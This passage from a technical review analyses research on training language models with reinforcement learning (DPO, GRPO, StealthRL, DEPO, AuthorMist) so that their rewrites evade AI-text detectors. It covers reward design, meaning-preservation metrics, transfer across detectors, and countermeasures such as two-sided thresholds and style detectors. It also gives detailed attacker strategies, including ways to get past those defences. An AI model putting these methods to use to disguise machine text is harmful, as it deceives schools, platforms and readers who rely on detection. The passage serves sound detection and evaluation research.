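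#### What changed after 2023

Direct reinforcement learning did much worse than DPO in Nicks and colleagues' 2023 experiments, but two years later GRPO was producing some of the strongest results. Nicks and colleagues don't name the reinforcement learning algorithms they tried, so any explanation of the difference is partly guesswork.

Online training could already work in 2023. That year, Kumarage and colleagues used PPO with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA against a retrained version of OpenAI's detector, and the detector's F1 on news fell from 0.96 to 0.54. They restricted what the policy could do with a small soft prompt, while Schneider and colleagues used handwritten rules. These restrictions may have kept training stable.

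Nicks and colleagues' main policy continued web pages from eight tokens, whereas newer policies rewrite existing text. Two continuations of the same prompt could be about different things, so a difference in their scores might have had more to do with subject than with style. Rewrites of the same text all express roughly the same content, so comparing their scores is more informative. The newer policies also started from chat models that could already paraphrase on request.

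The studies also differ in what they count as success. Nicks and colleagues rejected any DPO model whose perplexity on human text had risen by more than 1. Neither GRPO study set such a limit, and the perplexity of StealthRL's output under GPT-2 rose more than fivefold. The first measure evaluates the model and the second evaluates its writing, but the later work could still count a policy as successful that Nicks and colleagues would have rejected.

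GRPO may also have helped. David and Gervais say they preferred it to PPO and DPO for its efficiency and stability, but they didn't train the same rewriter with either alternative, and neither did Ranganath and Ramesh. Crediting the improvement to GRPO would require a comparison that holds the model, detector, number of queries and text quality fixed.

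## Keeping the meaning while lowering the detector score

The attacker wants text that people take for human writing, and a detector's score is a proxy for that. The score mostly matches people's judgement on ordinary prose but can differ from it on odd text. A policy whose only reward is the score will drift towards such text unless it is constrained. The reward then keeps rising while the writing gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

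Nicks and colleagues trained three DPO models against GPTZero that differed only in $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model.

| $\beta$ | Model's perplexity on human text | GPTZero's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 8.7 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 29.8 | 0.06 |

The last model wrote the text about lost battalions and Zener cards. From the same opening words, the other two wrote plausible beginnings of brain-imaging abstracts. Another table in the paper contradicts the 0.16 figure, but the problem is clear from the last two rows alone. Loosening the penalty from 0.5 to 0.05 tripled the perplexity. It also lowered the AUROC, but this helps the attacker very little because the AUROC was already far below chance.

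### Fluency after training

Nicks and colleagues also showed GPT-4 two continuations of the same prompt, one from the original Llama-2 and one from a version trained against OpenAI's RoBERTa-large detector, and asked which was more fluent and coherent.

| $\beta$ | Detector's AUROC | GPT-4 preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.71 | 54.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 52.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 41.1% |

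With a strong penalty, GPT-4 slightly favoured the trained model, but people didn't. Nicks and colleagues had two paid raters compare each of 182 pairs of short texts, and 61% of the judgements favoured the untouched model. Both raters preferred the untouched model in 41% of pairs, both preferred the trained model in 19%, and they disagreed on the rest.

Nicks and colleagues describe the human raters' preference as similar in size to GPT-4's and opposite in direction. However, the human preference was 11 points from an even split, while GPT-4's was only 2 to 5 points. The raters also read text from a different model, which was trained against the Originality detector and had a larger rise in perplexity. So it is unclear whether people and GPT-4 would disagree about the same text.

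A fluency test also misses many errors in content. One printed sample from the model trained against RoBERTa-large gives the share of students seeking drug counselling at a university as 0.47% and the national average as "about 1,245.9 times higher", which would be over 500% of students. The model also produces made-up claims before this training, so the training may not be the cause.

A bigger model can recover some of the lost fluency. Nicks and colleagues trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters using the loosest penalty. The two models evaded the detector about equally well, but GPT-4 preferred the larger one's text in 72.8% of comparisons.

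These models were continuing web pages, so they had no source text whose meaning they needed to preserve. A paraphraser does, and its rewrite can change that meaning even when it is fluent and evades the detector.

### How researchers measure meaning

The check that takes the least compute is embedding similarity, which StealthRL uses in its reward. It compares one vector for the original $x$ with one for the rewrite $y$. Each vector summarises a whole passage, so an edit that reverses the meaning may hardly change the vector. In *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured a similarity of 0.997 between a sentence in which Alicia gives Marcus a camera and one in which Marcus gives it to Alicia. Swapping "adults" and "children" in a sentence about whom a vaccine protects gave 0.994. The score also depends on the encoder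 and on how it combines word vectors, as *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out, so a similarity of 0.90 can mean different things in different papers.

BERTScore works token by token. A network gives every token a vector that reflects its context, and the measure matches each token with the most similar one in the other text:

$$P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\max_i \cos(x_i,y_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_j \cos(x_i,y_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

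Precision $P$ falls when the rewrite adds material, and recall $R$ falls when the rewrite omits material. Most papers report only $F_1$, so readers can't tell which of the two happened.

Wang, Shen and colleagues tested BERTScore and embedding similarity on 143 sentences, each altered by one small change of meaning. On average, BERTScore fell by 8.9% and embedding similarity by 3.9%. When the change swapped who did what to whom, the drops were 6.1% and 0.5%. They chose BERTScore because of its larger drops, but noted that the two scales are not directly comparable.

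The test is easier than the real task because its uncorrupted rewrites were nearly copies of the originals, scoring almost 1 on both measures, so any edit to them stands out. A real paraphrase changes most of the wording. Wang, Shen and colleagues' untrained paraphraser averaged a BERTScore of 0.854, while the sentence with Alicia and Marcus swapped scored 0.917, so any threshold low enough to accept a paraphrase with the average score would also accept the swap.

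Two-way entailment is stricter. A language-inference model estimates whether the original and the rewrite each follow from the other. A rewrite that follows from the original but doesn't entail it has probably left something out, and one that entails the original but doesn't follow from it has probably added something. But one missing detail can break the entailment for a whole passage, so a low score doesn't show how much is wrong. The inference model can also make mistakes, and its score doesn't measure the quality of the prose.

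Human readers and language-model judges can notice any kind of difference between two texts, but their ratings depend on the question they are asked. On the five-point scale that Wang, Shen and colleagues gave their judge, a 4 allows minor factual differences. When an attack replaced many letters with look-alikes, the judge's ratings averaged 4.62 because it could still read the texts, while the BERTScore was 0.34.

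None of these measures checks whether particular facts survive the rewrite. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) checks this for 11 commercial "humanizers", services that rewrite machine text to get it past detectors. A program extracted the numbers, names and quoted phrases from each original and looked for them in the rewrite. Depending on the tool, 35–65% of the documents that contained any of these items had at least one changed or dropped. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, and many of those were sample wordings or terms, where a change does little harm. When only numbers and names were counted, the range was 11–58%.

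Wang, Zhu and Chen had just 20 such documents per tool and validated the program using only AI annotators. They found no reliable link between evading detectors and losing facts. The two tools that evaded detectors least still altered something in about half of the documents. These companies have not disclosed how they built their tools, so the results apply more to rewriting in general than to evasion training. An open humanizer tested on US government texts kept at least 97% of numbers and names, so large losses are avoidable.

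### StealthRL's scores for meaning

Ranganath and Ramesh scored StealthRL's rewrites with most of these measures. The last two columns are ratings out of 5 by a language-model judge.

| Rewriter | Embedding similarity | BERTScore | Two-way entailment | Writing quality | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 0.974 | 0.926 | 0.967 | 3.78 | 4.06 |
| AuthorMist | 0.958 | 0.902 | 0.829 | 3.15 | 3.70 |
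| Look-alike letters | 0.923 | 0.773 | 0.847 | 1.97 | 2.92 |
| StealthRL | 0.901 | 0.868 | 0.316 | 2.51 | 2.64 |

StealthRL is only 0.07 behind plain paraphrase on embedding similarity, but it has lost two thirds of the entailment score. The judge's ratings support the entailment figure. On the judge's scale for meaning, a 3 means that important details differ, and a 2 means that the text has kept the topic but lost most of the meaning. The rewrites printed in the paper are much better than these averages. For example, one on photosynthesis keeps both stages of the process, in the right order.

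The similarity term in StealthRL's reward did little to preserve meaning. In small trials with different weights on similarity, average similarity stayed between 0.964 and 0.978 and was highest in the run with zero weight. A reward that barely varies provides only a weak training signal.

Similarity, like perplexity, was worse in the main test than in the trial Ranganath and Ramesh used to select the policy. In the selection trial, the selected policy had a similarity of 0.973 and a quality rating of 4.10, while the rejected policy, trained without the similarity reward, had 0.909 and 1.63. In the main test, the selected policy's similarity was 0.901, close to the rejected policy's earlier score. Another small trial of the selected policy also gave about 0.90, so Ranganath and Ramesh may have tested a different version from the one in the selection trial.

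### DEPO: meaning as a constraint

When a reward adds similarity to evasion with a fixed weight, a policy can give up meaning as long as it gains enough evasion in return. Wang, Shen and colleagues instead set a minimum for meaning and maximise evasion subject to it. Their method is called Detector Evasion Policy Optimization, or DEPO:

$$\max_\theta\ J_{\text{det}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{sem}}(\theta) \ge \tau.$$

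$J_{\text{det}}$ is the average of $1 - P_{\text{detector}}(y)$ minus the usual KL penalty, $J_{\text{sem}}$ is the average BERTScore between original and rewrite, and $\tau$ is the minimum, 0.85 in the main experiments. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to turn it into a price. The Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\lambda) = J_{\text{det}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(J_{\text{sem}}(\theta) - \tau\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

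and training looks for $\min_{\lambda}\max_{\theta}\mathcal{L}$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of lost meaning. The policy's weights move to raise $\mathcal{L}$, and $\lambda$ moves to lower it, which means that $\lambda$ rises when the average BERTScore is under the minimum and falls when it is over.

In practice, DEPO samples a group of rewrites for each text, as GRPO does. It computes one advantage from the detector's scores and another from the BERTScores, each relative to the group, and adds them:

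$$A_i = A^{\text{det}}_i + \lambda_t A^{\text{sem}}_i, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_t - \eta\,(\mu_{\text{sem}} - \tau)\big).$$

Here $\mu_{\text{sem}}$ is the group's average BERTScore and $\eta$ is a step size.

In an invented example, the four rewrites from the GRPO section have BERTScores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.84 and 0.74, and $\lambda_t$ is 0.5. The scores have a mean of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.062.

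| Rewrite | BERTScore | Detector advantage | Meaning advantage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −1.30 | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| B | 0.88 | −0.56 | 0.65 | −0.23 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.74 | 1.30 | −1.62 | 0.49 |

D evades the detector best, but C now has the highest advantage because it keeps more of the original. The average of 0.84 is 0.01 below the minimum, so with $\eta = 2$ the multiplier rises from 0.50 to 0.52. If later groups also fall short, the multiplier keeps rising, and once it passes about 0.80, a rewrite like D would have a negative advantage. If the next group averaged 0.87, the multiplier would fall to 0.48.

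At any moment, DEPO still maximises a weighted sum, but it searches automatically for a weight that meets the minimum. An attacker would otherwise have to find this weight by trial and error.

The constraint applies to the average, so a policy could meet it by copying half of the texts and garbling the rest. It also relies on BERTScore, which gives a high score to a sentence even if it reverses who did what to whom.

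#### Results against the MAGE detector

Wang, Shen and colleagues trained DEPO and several alternatives against the MAGE detector and tested them on 1,600 machine-generated texts. The table shows attack success at the detector's ordinary threshold of 0.5 and at a 1% false positive rate.

| Method | BERTScore | Success at 0.5 | Success at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | – | 0.007 | 0.078 |
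| Plain paraphrase | 0.854 | 0.030 | 0.276 |
| Detector reward only | 0.798 | 0.895 | 0.995 |
| Fixed weight on meaning, 0.1 | 0.805 | 0.913 | 0.994 |
| Fixed weight on meaning, 0.3 | 0.834 | 0.768 | 0.953 |
| Fixed weight on meaning, 0.5 | 0.837 | 0.347 | 0.668 |
| DEPO | 0.857 | 0.725 | 0.957 |

DEPO kept BERTScore at the level of a plain paraphrase while raising attack success from 0.030 to 0.725. Without the constraint, attack success was 0.895 and BERTScore was 0.798. At a 1% false positive rate, the constraint lowered attack success by only about four percentage points.

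The fixed weight of 0.5 did worse than DEPO on both meaning and evasion, which is odd because the methods differ mainly in how they set the weight. One of the rewrites printed for the fixed weight ends by calling the text "accurate, and fully paraphrased", with "no extra elements". This looks like over-optimisation, and the detector scored the text as certainly human. Only one run is reported per weight, so the weak result may come more from a bad training run than from a flaw in fixed weights.

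In a smaller test, raising the minimum similarity from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the average "human" score from 0.867 to 0.707, and raising it to 0.90 nearly eliminated evasion, with a score of 0.019. An ordinary paraphrase has a similarity of about 0.85, so a minimum of 0.90 requires the policy to stay closer to the original than a paraphrase normally does.

The evidence that the constraint protected the meaning is weaker. A language-model judge rated 300 of the rewrites and gave DEPO 4.94 out of 5, plain paraphrase 4.96, and the policy with only a detector reward 4.89. These scores are close, so either the judge missed real losses of meaning, or the detector-only policy's lower BERTScore mostly reflects freer wording.

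The minimum BERTScore also doesn't necessarily hold on new kinds of text. On academic peer reviews, DEPO averaged 0.825, which is below the minimum, though plain paraphrase scored even lower, at 0.818.

### Two BERTScores for StealthRL

Wang, Shen and colleagues also ran StealthRL on their own test texts and got a BERTScore of 0.613, whereas Ranganath and Ramesh reported 0.868. Part of the difference probably comes from the network that computes the score. Wang, Shen and colleagues used a DeBERTa model, and Ranganath and Ramesh don't name theirs. The software's default is RoBERTa-large, according to PyPI's *BERTScore* page. According to an earlier version of the page, RoBERTa models give good and bad texts very similar scores. *BERTScore* (2019) suggests correcting for this by subtracting the average score $b$ of random sentence pairs and dividing by $1-b$, with a separate $b$ for each network.

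Other rewriters' scores give a sense of how large this effect might be. Plain paraphrase scored 0.926 in the StealthRL paper and 0.854 in the DEPO paper, while AuthorMist scored 0.902 and 0.810, so each one's distance from a perfect 1 roughly doubled. If StealthRL's distance also doubled, its score of 0.868 would become about 0.74, which leaves a gap of about 0.13.

Missing text could explain the rest. In the one example that Wang, Shen and colleagues print, the original is a short news item about a rower whom Snoop Dogg wrongly congratulated on winning Olympic gold. StealthRL's version keeps only the first sentence, which says she finished 20th, and scores 0.640. Such a rewrite can have high precision and low recall. With $P = 0.9$ and $R = 0.5$, for instance, $F_1$ is 0.64. If many rewrites in the StealthRL paper's own test also omitted text, that would help explain their low entailment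 score. The rerun may also have used different generation settings or another version of the policy.

The rerun is weak evidence that DEPO is the better attack, because DEPO's training used the MAGE detector and StealthRL's did not. The two papers agree more on how well StealthRL preserves meaning than their BERTScores suggest. Wang, Shen and colleagues' judge gave it 2.94 out of 5, close to the 2.64 in the original paper.

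### What evasion is worth when the meaning changes

Attack success rates count a rewrite as a success even if it changes the meaning. A more useful measure would be the share of rewrites that both evade the detector and keep the meaning. Neither paper reports this, but we can estimate a rough range from the separate figures if we treat an entailment score as the share of rewrites that kept the meaning. StealthRL's score of 0.316 would then mean that 31.6% of its rewrites kept the meaning. Of all its rewrites, 91.1% evaded the MAGE detector at a 1% false positive rate, so between 23% and 32% did both. On the same assumption, 96.7% of plain paraphrases kept the meaning and 28.0% evaded the detector, so between 25% and 28% did both.

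By this count, training gained almost nothing against the one strong detector in the test. Averaged over all four detectors, plain paraphrase scores 68–72% and the trained models score 29–32%. The count is crude, because an average entailment score is not the share of texts that are faithful, and a rewrite can fail the entailment test and still be usable. DEPO would probably do much better on this count, given its judge's ratings, but Wang, Shen and colleagues didn't test entailment or check individual facts.

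How much a loss of meaning matters depends on the use. Someone who floods a site with fake reviews or runs a network of bots needs readable, on-topic posts, but can accept a rewrite that praises the hotel's pool instead of its breakfast. For them, losing fluency is a bigger problem than losing meaning. A student needs the essay to answer the question, but can read the rewrite and fix it, which takes some of the time the model was supposed to save.

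In news, medical advice or a peer review, small factual errors are the worst because readers will notice garbled prose but miss a changed dose or a finding credited to the wrong group. They may also be less likely to check the text if a detector has labeled it human. An attacker who cares about accuracy can generate several rewrites and keep one that passes a fact check. Numbers and names are easy to check this way, but checking that an argument still holds takes someone who understands it.

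## Transfer to unseen detectors, and the traces that remain

An attacker often doesn't know which detector a school or platform runs, or can't query it often enough to train against it. Evasion training then helps only if it transfers, meaning that a policy trained against one detector also evades others. Transfer also matters to defenders, because if evasion doesn't transfer to a detector, that detector can still catch the text.

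### Why training against one detector affects another

Let $s_1$ be the AI-score from the detector used in training and $s_2$ the AI-score from a different one. The best policy for a given KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by a factor that shrinks as $s_1$ grows. When the penalty is strong and the policy changes only slightly, the average of $s_2$ changes by

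$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s_2] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s_2] \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_1, s_2).$$

The covariance is positive if the two scores tend to rise and fall together across the reference model's outputs. Two detectors that both penalise predictable wording have a positive covariance, so training against either one lowers both scores. If the other detector relies on an unrelated feature, its average score barely changes. If odd word choice raises the other detector's score but lowers the training detector's, training makes the text easier for the other detector to catch.

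The formula holds only for small changes. With longer training, the policy can produce text that the reference model almost never wrote, and the two scores may be related differently for that text.

### Transfer between related detectors

Nicks and colleagues tested each of their DPO-trained Llama-2 models on every detector in the same group. Their six open detectors form three pairs: two RoBERTa classifiers, two that use each token's probability or rank, and two (DetectGPT and DetectLLM) that measure how a score changes when the text is slightly reworded. The last two columns below are calculated from their results.

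| Trained against | Its own AUROC after training | Median AUROC over all six | Fall on its partner | Average fall on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| DetectGPT | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Log rank | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| DetectLLM | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

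(For DetectGPT the paper gives a median of 0.53, but its own entries give about 0.57.)

Transfer within a pair was substantial. Outside the pair, AUROC fell only slightly on average for every model except the one trained against log rank, which lowered RoBERTa-large's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.58. Training against RoBERTa-large itself lowered it only to 0.63.

Nicks and colleagues conclude that evasion transfers better when the policy is trained against a detector that is harder to optimise against. They reason that a strong detector relies on features that any accurate detector would use, so a policy that learns to remove those features should evade other detectors too. As evidence, they note that training against the log-probability detector, which was easy to beat, left a high median AUROC across the detectors, while training against RoBERTa-large or log rank, which were harder to beat, left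 a lower median. They treat DetectGPT as an outlier.

The evidence for this is weak. With DetectGPT removed, the trend is based on only five models, and the median includes the detector that each model was trained against. On the four detectors outside the pair, the average fall shows no clear relation to how hard the target detector was to evade. The models had also changed by different amounts from the original. The log-rank model's perplexity on human text had risen by 1.0, compared with 0.3 for the RoBERTa-large and log-probability models. This difference may explain part of the log-rank model's wider effect.

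Training against a free detector can help an attacker evade a commercial one. Training against RoBERTa-large lowered Originality's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69, close to the 0.62 reached by training against Originality itself. Nicks and colleagues attribute this to Originality's use of a similar network. The same model did not evade Sapling or GPTZero, whose AUROCs rose from 0.75 to 0.76 and from 0.57 to 0.63, respectively. Nicks and colleagues report an average fall of 0.15 across the four commercial detectors, but the figures in their table give 0.08, mostly from Originality.

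### AuthorMist's uneven matrix

David and Gervais tested each of their six GRPO-trained rewriters on all six detectors. The table shows the percentage of machine texts that passed as human. Each of the last six columns shows results for one rewriter, named after the detector it was trained against.

| Tested on | Unaltered | GPTZero | OpenAI | HelloSimpleAI | Sapling | Originality | Winston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
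| GPTZero | 4 | 92 | 2 | 10 | 41 | 84 | 86 |
| OpenAI | 100 | 19 | 96 | 42 | 85 | 93 | 52 |
| HelloSimpleAI | 50 | 82 | 82 | 98 | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Sapling | 2 | 99 | 2 | 23 | 98 | 100 | 97 |
| Originality | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 94 | 68 |
| Winston | 33 | 100 | 12 | 73 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 32 | 73 | 32 | 41 | 71 | 95 | 84 |

The Originality rewriter had a mean success rate of 95%. The OpenAI rewriter's was 32%, which is no better than the rate for unaltered text, and against Winston its rewrites did worse than the unaltered text.

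OpenAI's detector and HelloSimpleAI were the weakest on unaltered text, and training against them transferred worst. Training against the other four detectors, which were all strong on unaltered text, produced mean success rates of 71–95%. This supports a narrower version of Nicks and colleagues' claim, namely that a policy learns more from a detector that already works well on its text before training. OpenAI's detector flagged none of the unaltered texts, so its scores probably varied too little to guide the training. That would also explain why transfer between it and Originality went only one way.

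This was not a clean test of transfer, however, because AuthorMist picks the best of its eight tries by average detector score. If that average covers all six detectors, none of them was really unseen. Later tests by Wang and colleagues are more informative. On texts from the RAID benchmark, 90% of an AuthorMist rewriter's output passed Binoculars and 96% passed Fast-DetectGPT, compared with 36% and 27% of plain paraphrases. Only 7% of the rewriter's output passed the MAGE classifier. The rewriter's ability to evade detection therefore transferred well to detectors based on token probability, but much less well to a classifier trained on many kinds of machine text.

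### Detectors held out of training

StealthRL tested transfer by training against OpenAI's RoBERTa detector and Fast-DetectGPT and holding out Binoculars and MAGE. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars' detection rate fell from 37% to 0.2%, as low as the rates of the two training detectors. This is to be expected, because Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both compare how surprising the text is with how surprising a machine's text would be in the same places.

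MAGE is harder to evade, and the result depends heavily on the threshold. Ranganath and Ramesh found that MAGE's detection rate fell from 84% to 9% at a 1% false positive rate, and from 93% to 27% at 5%. When Wang and colleagues ran StealthRL on their own sample, 79% of the rewrites passed MAGE at a 1% false positive rate, but only 2% passed at its usual threshold of 0.5. StealthRL lowered the scores enough to pass the stricter threshold, though almost all of them stayed on the machine side of 0.5.

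Wang and colleagues also tried RADAR, a detector trained partly on paraphrases made to fool it. On RAID texts at a 1% false positive rate, RADAR caught 37% of unaltered machine texts, 17% of plain paraphrases and 66% of StealthRL's rewrites. StealthRL's training therefore made the text much easier for RADAR to catch. AuthorMist had a similar effect on OpenAI's detector, whose AUROC rose from 0.62 on unaltered text to between 0.77 and 0.98, depending on the rewriter. The detector's AUROC also rose to 0.99 on text paraphrased by DIPPER, which was never trained against a detector, so the increase may be due as much to patterns that a small rewriting model leaves in text as to the reward.

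An attacker who trains against one detector and never checks others could therefore end up worse off. A defender can benefit from running several different kinds of detectors, though each additional one adds false positives unless the defender raises its threshold.

### Changing DEPO's reward detector

Wang and colleagues trained their main DEPO policy on MAGE texts with the MAGE detector as the reward, and another policy on RAID texts with RADAR as the reward. They then compared the two policies on RAID. The table shows the share of texts that passed as human.

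| Detector | Unaltered, first test | MAGE-trained policy | Unaltered, second test | RADAR-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| RADAR | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI) | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Binoculars | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

Changing the reward raised success against RADAR from 0.65 to 0.95 and lowered it against MAGE from 0.86 to 0.19. Wang and colleagues conclude that the reward detector mostly determines which detectors an attack works best against.

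The MAGE figures support this clearly, since both tests start from zero. The RADAR comparison is less clean, because RADAR missed 10% of unaltered texts in the test of the MAGE-trained policy and 44% in the test of the RADAR-trained one. Success rose by 55 percentage points with the MAGE-trained policy and by 51 with the RADAR-trained one. The RADAR-trained policy still did better in proportion, eliminating 91% of RADAR's detections compared with 61% for the MAGE-trained policy.

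The two policies differ in their training texts as well as their reward, so either could explain the pattern. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested both policies on both datasets, but this varied only the test texts. Separating the two causes would require a policy trained on MAGE texts with RADAR as the reward.

Both policies did well against the other three detectors. This suggests that evasion training changes some features that many detectors use, such as word predictability, and others that mainly affect the detector used in the reward.

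A detector built for one kind of text can be harder to evade. Wang and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier on academic peer reviews from 2017–2019 and tested it on reviews from 2020–2022. At its ordinary threshold, 41% of the MAGE-trained policy's rewrites passed, up from 3% of unaltered reviews. But the detector's AUROC was still about 0.99, so the rewrites' scores remained mostly separate from those of human reviews, and there must be another threshold at which the detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by more than 80 percentage points.

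### Past the human range

StealthRL lowered Binoculars' AUROC from 0.705 to 0.055, which means Binoculars usually rates the rewrites as more human-like than human writing. Reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.945, so its scores distinguish the rewrites from human writing better than they distinguished the unaltered text.

Other policies overshot too, even on detectors they had not trained against. AuthorMist's Originality rewriter lowered HelloSimpleAI's AUROC to 0.07 and Sapling's to 0.13. Some of the rewrites reached a perplexity of 300–400, while human texts in the same test had a median of roughly 50–75. AuthorMist nevertheless describes the higher perplexity of its rewrites as a move towards human writing.

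An ordinary detector misses this because it flags only scores above a threshold. A two-sided test also flags scores that are too far below the human range:

$$\text{flag } x \quad \text{if} \quad s(x) > t_{\text{high}} \ \text{ or } \ s(x) < t_{\text{low}}.$$

A defender can keep the false positive rate at 1% by setting the two thresholds so that 0.5% of human texts lie beyond each. If human and machine scores follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.055 means that the average rewrite scores 2.26 standard deviations below the average human text. A one-sided test at the same false positive rate would then catch almost none of the rewrites, while the two-sided test would catch about 38%. That is close to the 37% of unaltered machine text that Binoculars caught in StealthRL's experiment. Real scores may not follow normal curves, so the true figure could be quite different.

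The test allows only half as many false positives at the upper end, so it catches somewhat less of the ordinary machine text. It also puts a new group of people at risk of being wrongly flagged, those whose writing is unusually hard to predict, perhaps because it is experimental or full of errors.

An attacker can respond by rewarding scores close to the human average instead of ever lower scores, or by adding no further reward once a text is inside the human range. Under GRPO, equal rewards would then not push the policy toward still lower scores. If a defender checked whether the scores were too tightly bunched, the attacker could also train the model to match the spread of human scores. But the attacker would have to do this for every score the defender might compute, and for combinations of scores. A text with human-like perplexity can still combine perplexity, sentence length and punctuation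 in a way that human texts don't.

Limiting how much the text may change also seems to reduce overshoot. Against RADAR, a policy trained with only the detector reward had a 98% success rate and apparently lowered AUROC to about 0.21. With DEPO's minimum for meaning preservation, the success rate was 95% and AUROC stayed within 0.10 of chance (0.5).

Wang and colleagues report $|\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5|$, which is zero at chance and grows in either direction, so overshoot does not count as a success. By this measure, StealthRL's rewrites of MAGE texts were further from chance on Binoculars (0.45) than unaltered text was (0.19). The measure can still miss a difference in the shape of the score distributions. If half of the rewrites score far above the human range and half far below it, AUROC is 0.5, yet a two-sided test would catch nearly all of them.

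### A style that survives training

Detectors of writing style look for different evidence, and DPO has hardly affected them. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style*, trained Mistral-7B to write Reddit comments that evade either Fast-DetectGPT or a style detector. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | Style detector |
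|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Trained against Fast-DetectGPT | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Trained against the style detector | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Training against Fast-DetectGPT transferred almost completely to Binoculars, with heavy overshoot on both, but barely changed the style detector's score. Training against the style detector didn't lower that score either. It made the text easier for the other two detectors to catch, although the paper's discussion describes those two detectors' performance as degraded.

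The newer models in the 2026 version of the work showed the same pattern. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, while the style detector stayed at 0.96 even when it was the target.

One printed comment shows how both results can be true. In a reply to a post about *Game of Thrones*, the trained model drops the subjects of its sentences and uses many content words, which makes each word harder to predict. But it closes with "A testament to George R.R. Martin's captivating narrative," which few readers would think a Reddit user wrote.

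#### The 100 samples

In the 2026 experiment, the style detector compared each text with 100 samples from the same model before evasion training, whereas Fast-DetectGPT used no such samples. To produce them, a defender must first guess which model the attacker started from, which is realistic for a popular open model but not for a private one.

Two other results suggest that the advantage was not decisive. In the 2025 experiment, the style detector still scored 0.95 on the trained model with only one sample from the untouched model. Rivera Soto and colleagues also report that the detector's performance in that experiment stopped improving after five samples.

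They also tried samples from the wrong model. The scores below are AUROC computed only over thresholds that flag at most 1% of human texts, and 0.5 is again chance level.

| Text written by | Samples from the same model | Samples from the other two models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.86 and 0.82 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.92 | 0.91 and 0.88 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.81 | 0.75 and 0.76 |

Using another model's samples lowered the score by at most 0.06, so chat models seem to share much of their style. The test used text from ordinary models, and for such text a defender doesn't need to identify the exact model. Detecting text from an evasion-trained model with mismatched samples could be harder.

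### Imitating one person at a time

Some authors type only in capitals and others only in lower case, so a model can't become more like both at once. Rivera Soto and colleagues' own attack avoids this conflict by imitating one author at a time.

They took comments by about 63,000 Reddit users, chosen for their variety of style, and had Mistral-7B paraphrase each comment several times. Then they trained a model to turn the paraphrases back into the original, given other examples by the same author. This taught the model to add a particular person's writing habits to neutral machine prose. They then ran a round of DPO against their own classifier.

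To disguise a machine text, the attacker supplies 16 samples of someone's writing and runs the rewriter several times. After each round, the attacker keeps the candidates closest in meaning to the original, which requires no detector. The rewrites had an average embedding similarity to the original of 0.86, compared with 0.93 for paraphrases by GPT-4o mini.

On single documents, this attack defeated every detector tested, including the style detector. On blog posts by newer Qwen and Mistral models, the best detector's restricted AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.59. If the score was scaled in the usual way, 0.59 means the detector caught about 18% of the posts, averaged over false positive rates up to 1%. Qwen3-14B, prompted to tell human from machine text, performed at chance even on unaltered comments.

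### What more documents reveal

Detection recovers when several documents come from the same source, as the theory of repeated samples predicts. Rivera Soto and colleagues averaged each detector's scores over a set of documents and reported the best detector for each set size. These are the restricted AUROCs for the blog posts:

| Documents in the set | Unaltered | Rewritten in a person's style |
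|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.868 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The attack stayed effective for longer on shorter, more informal text. With ten documents, the best detector scored only 0.68 on Reddit comments and 0.62 on Amazon reviews. Rivera Soto and colleagues suggest that blogs are harder to imitate because the rewriter was trained on Reddit text.

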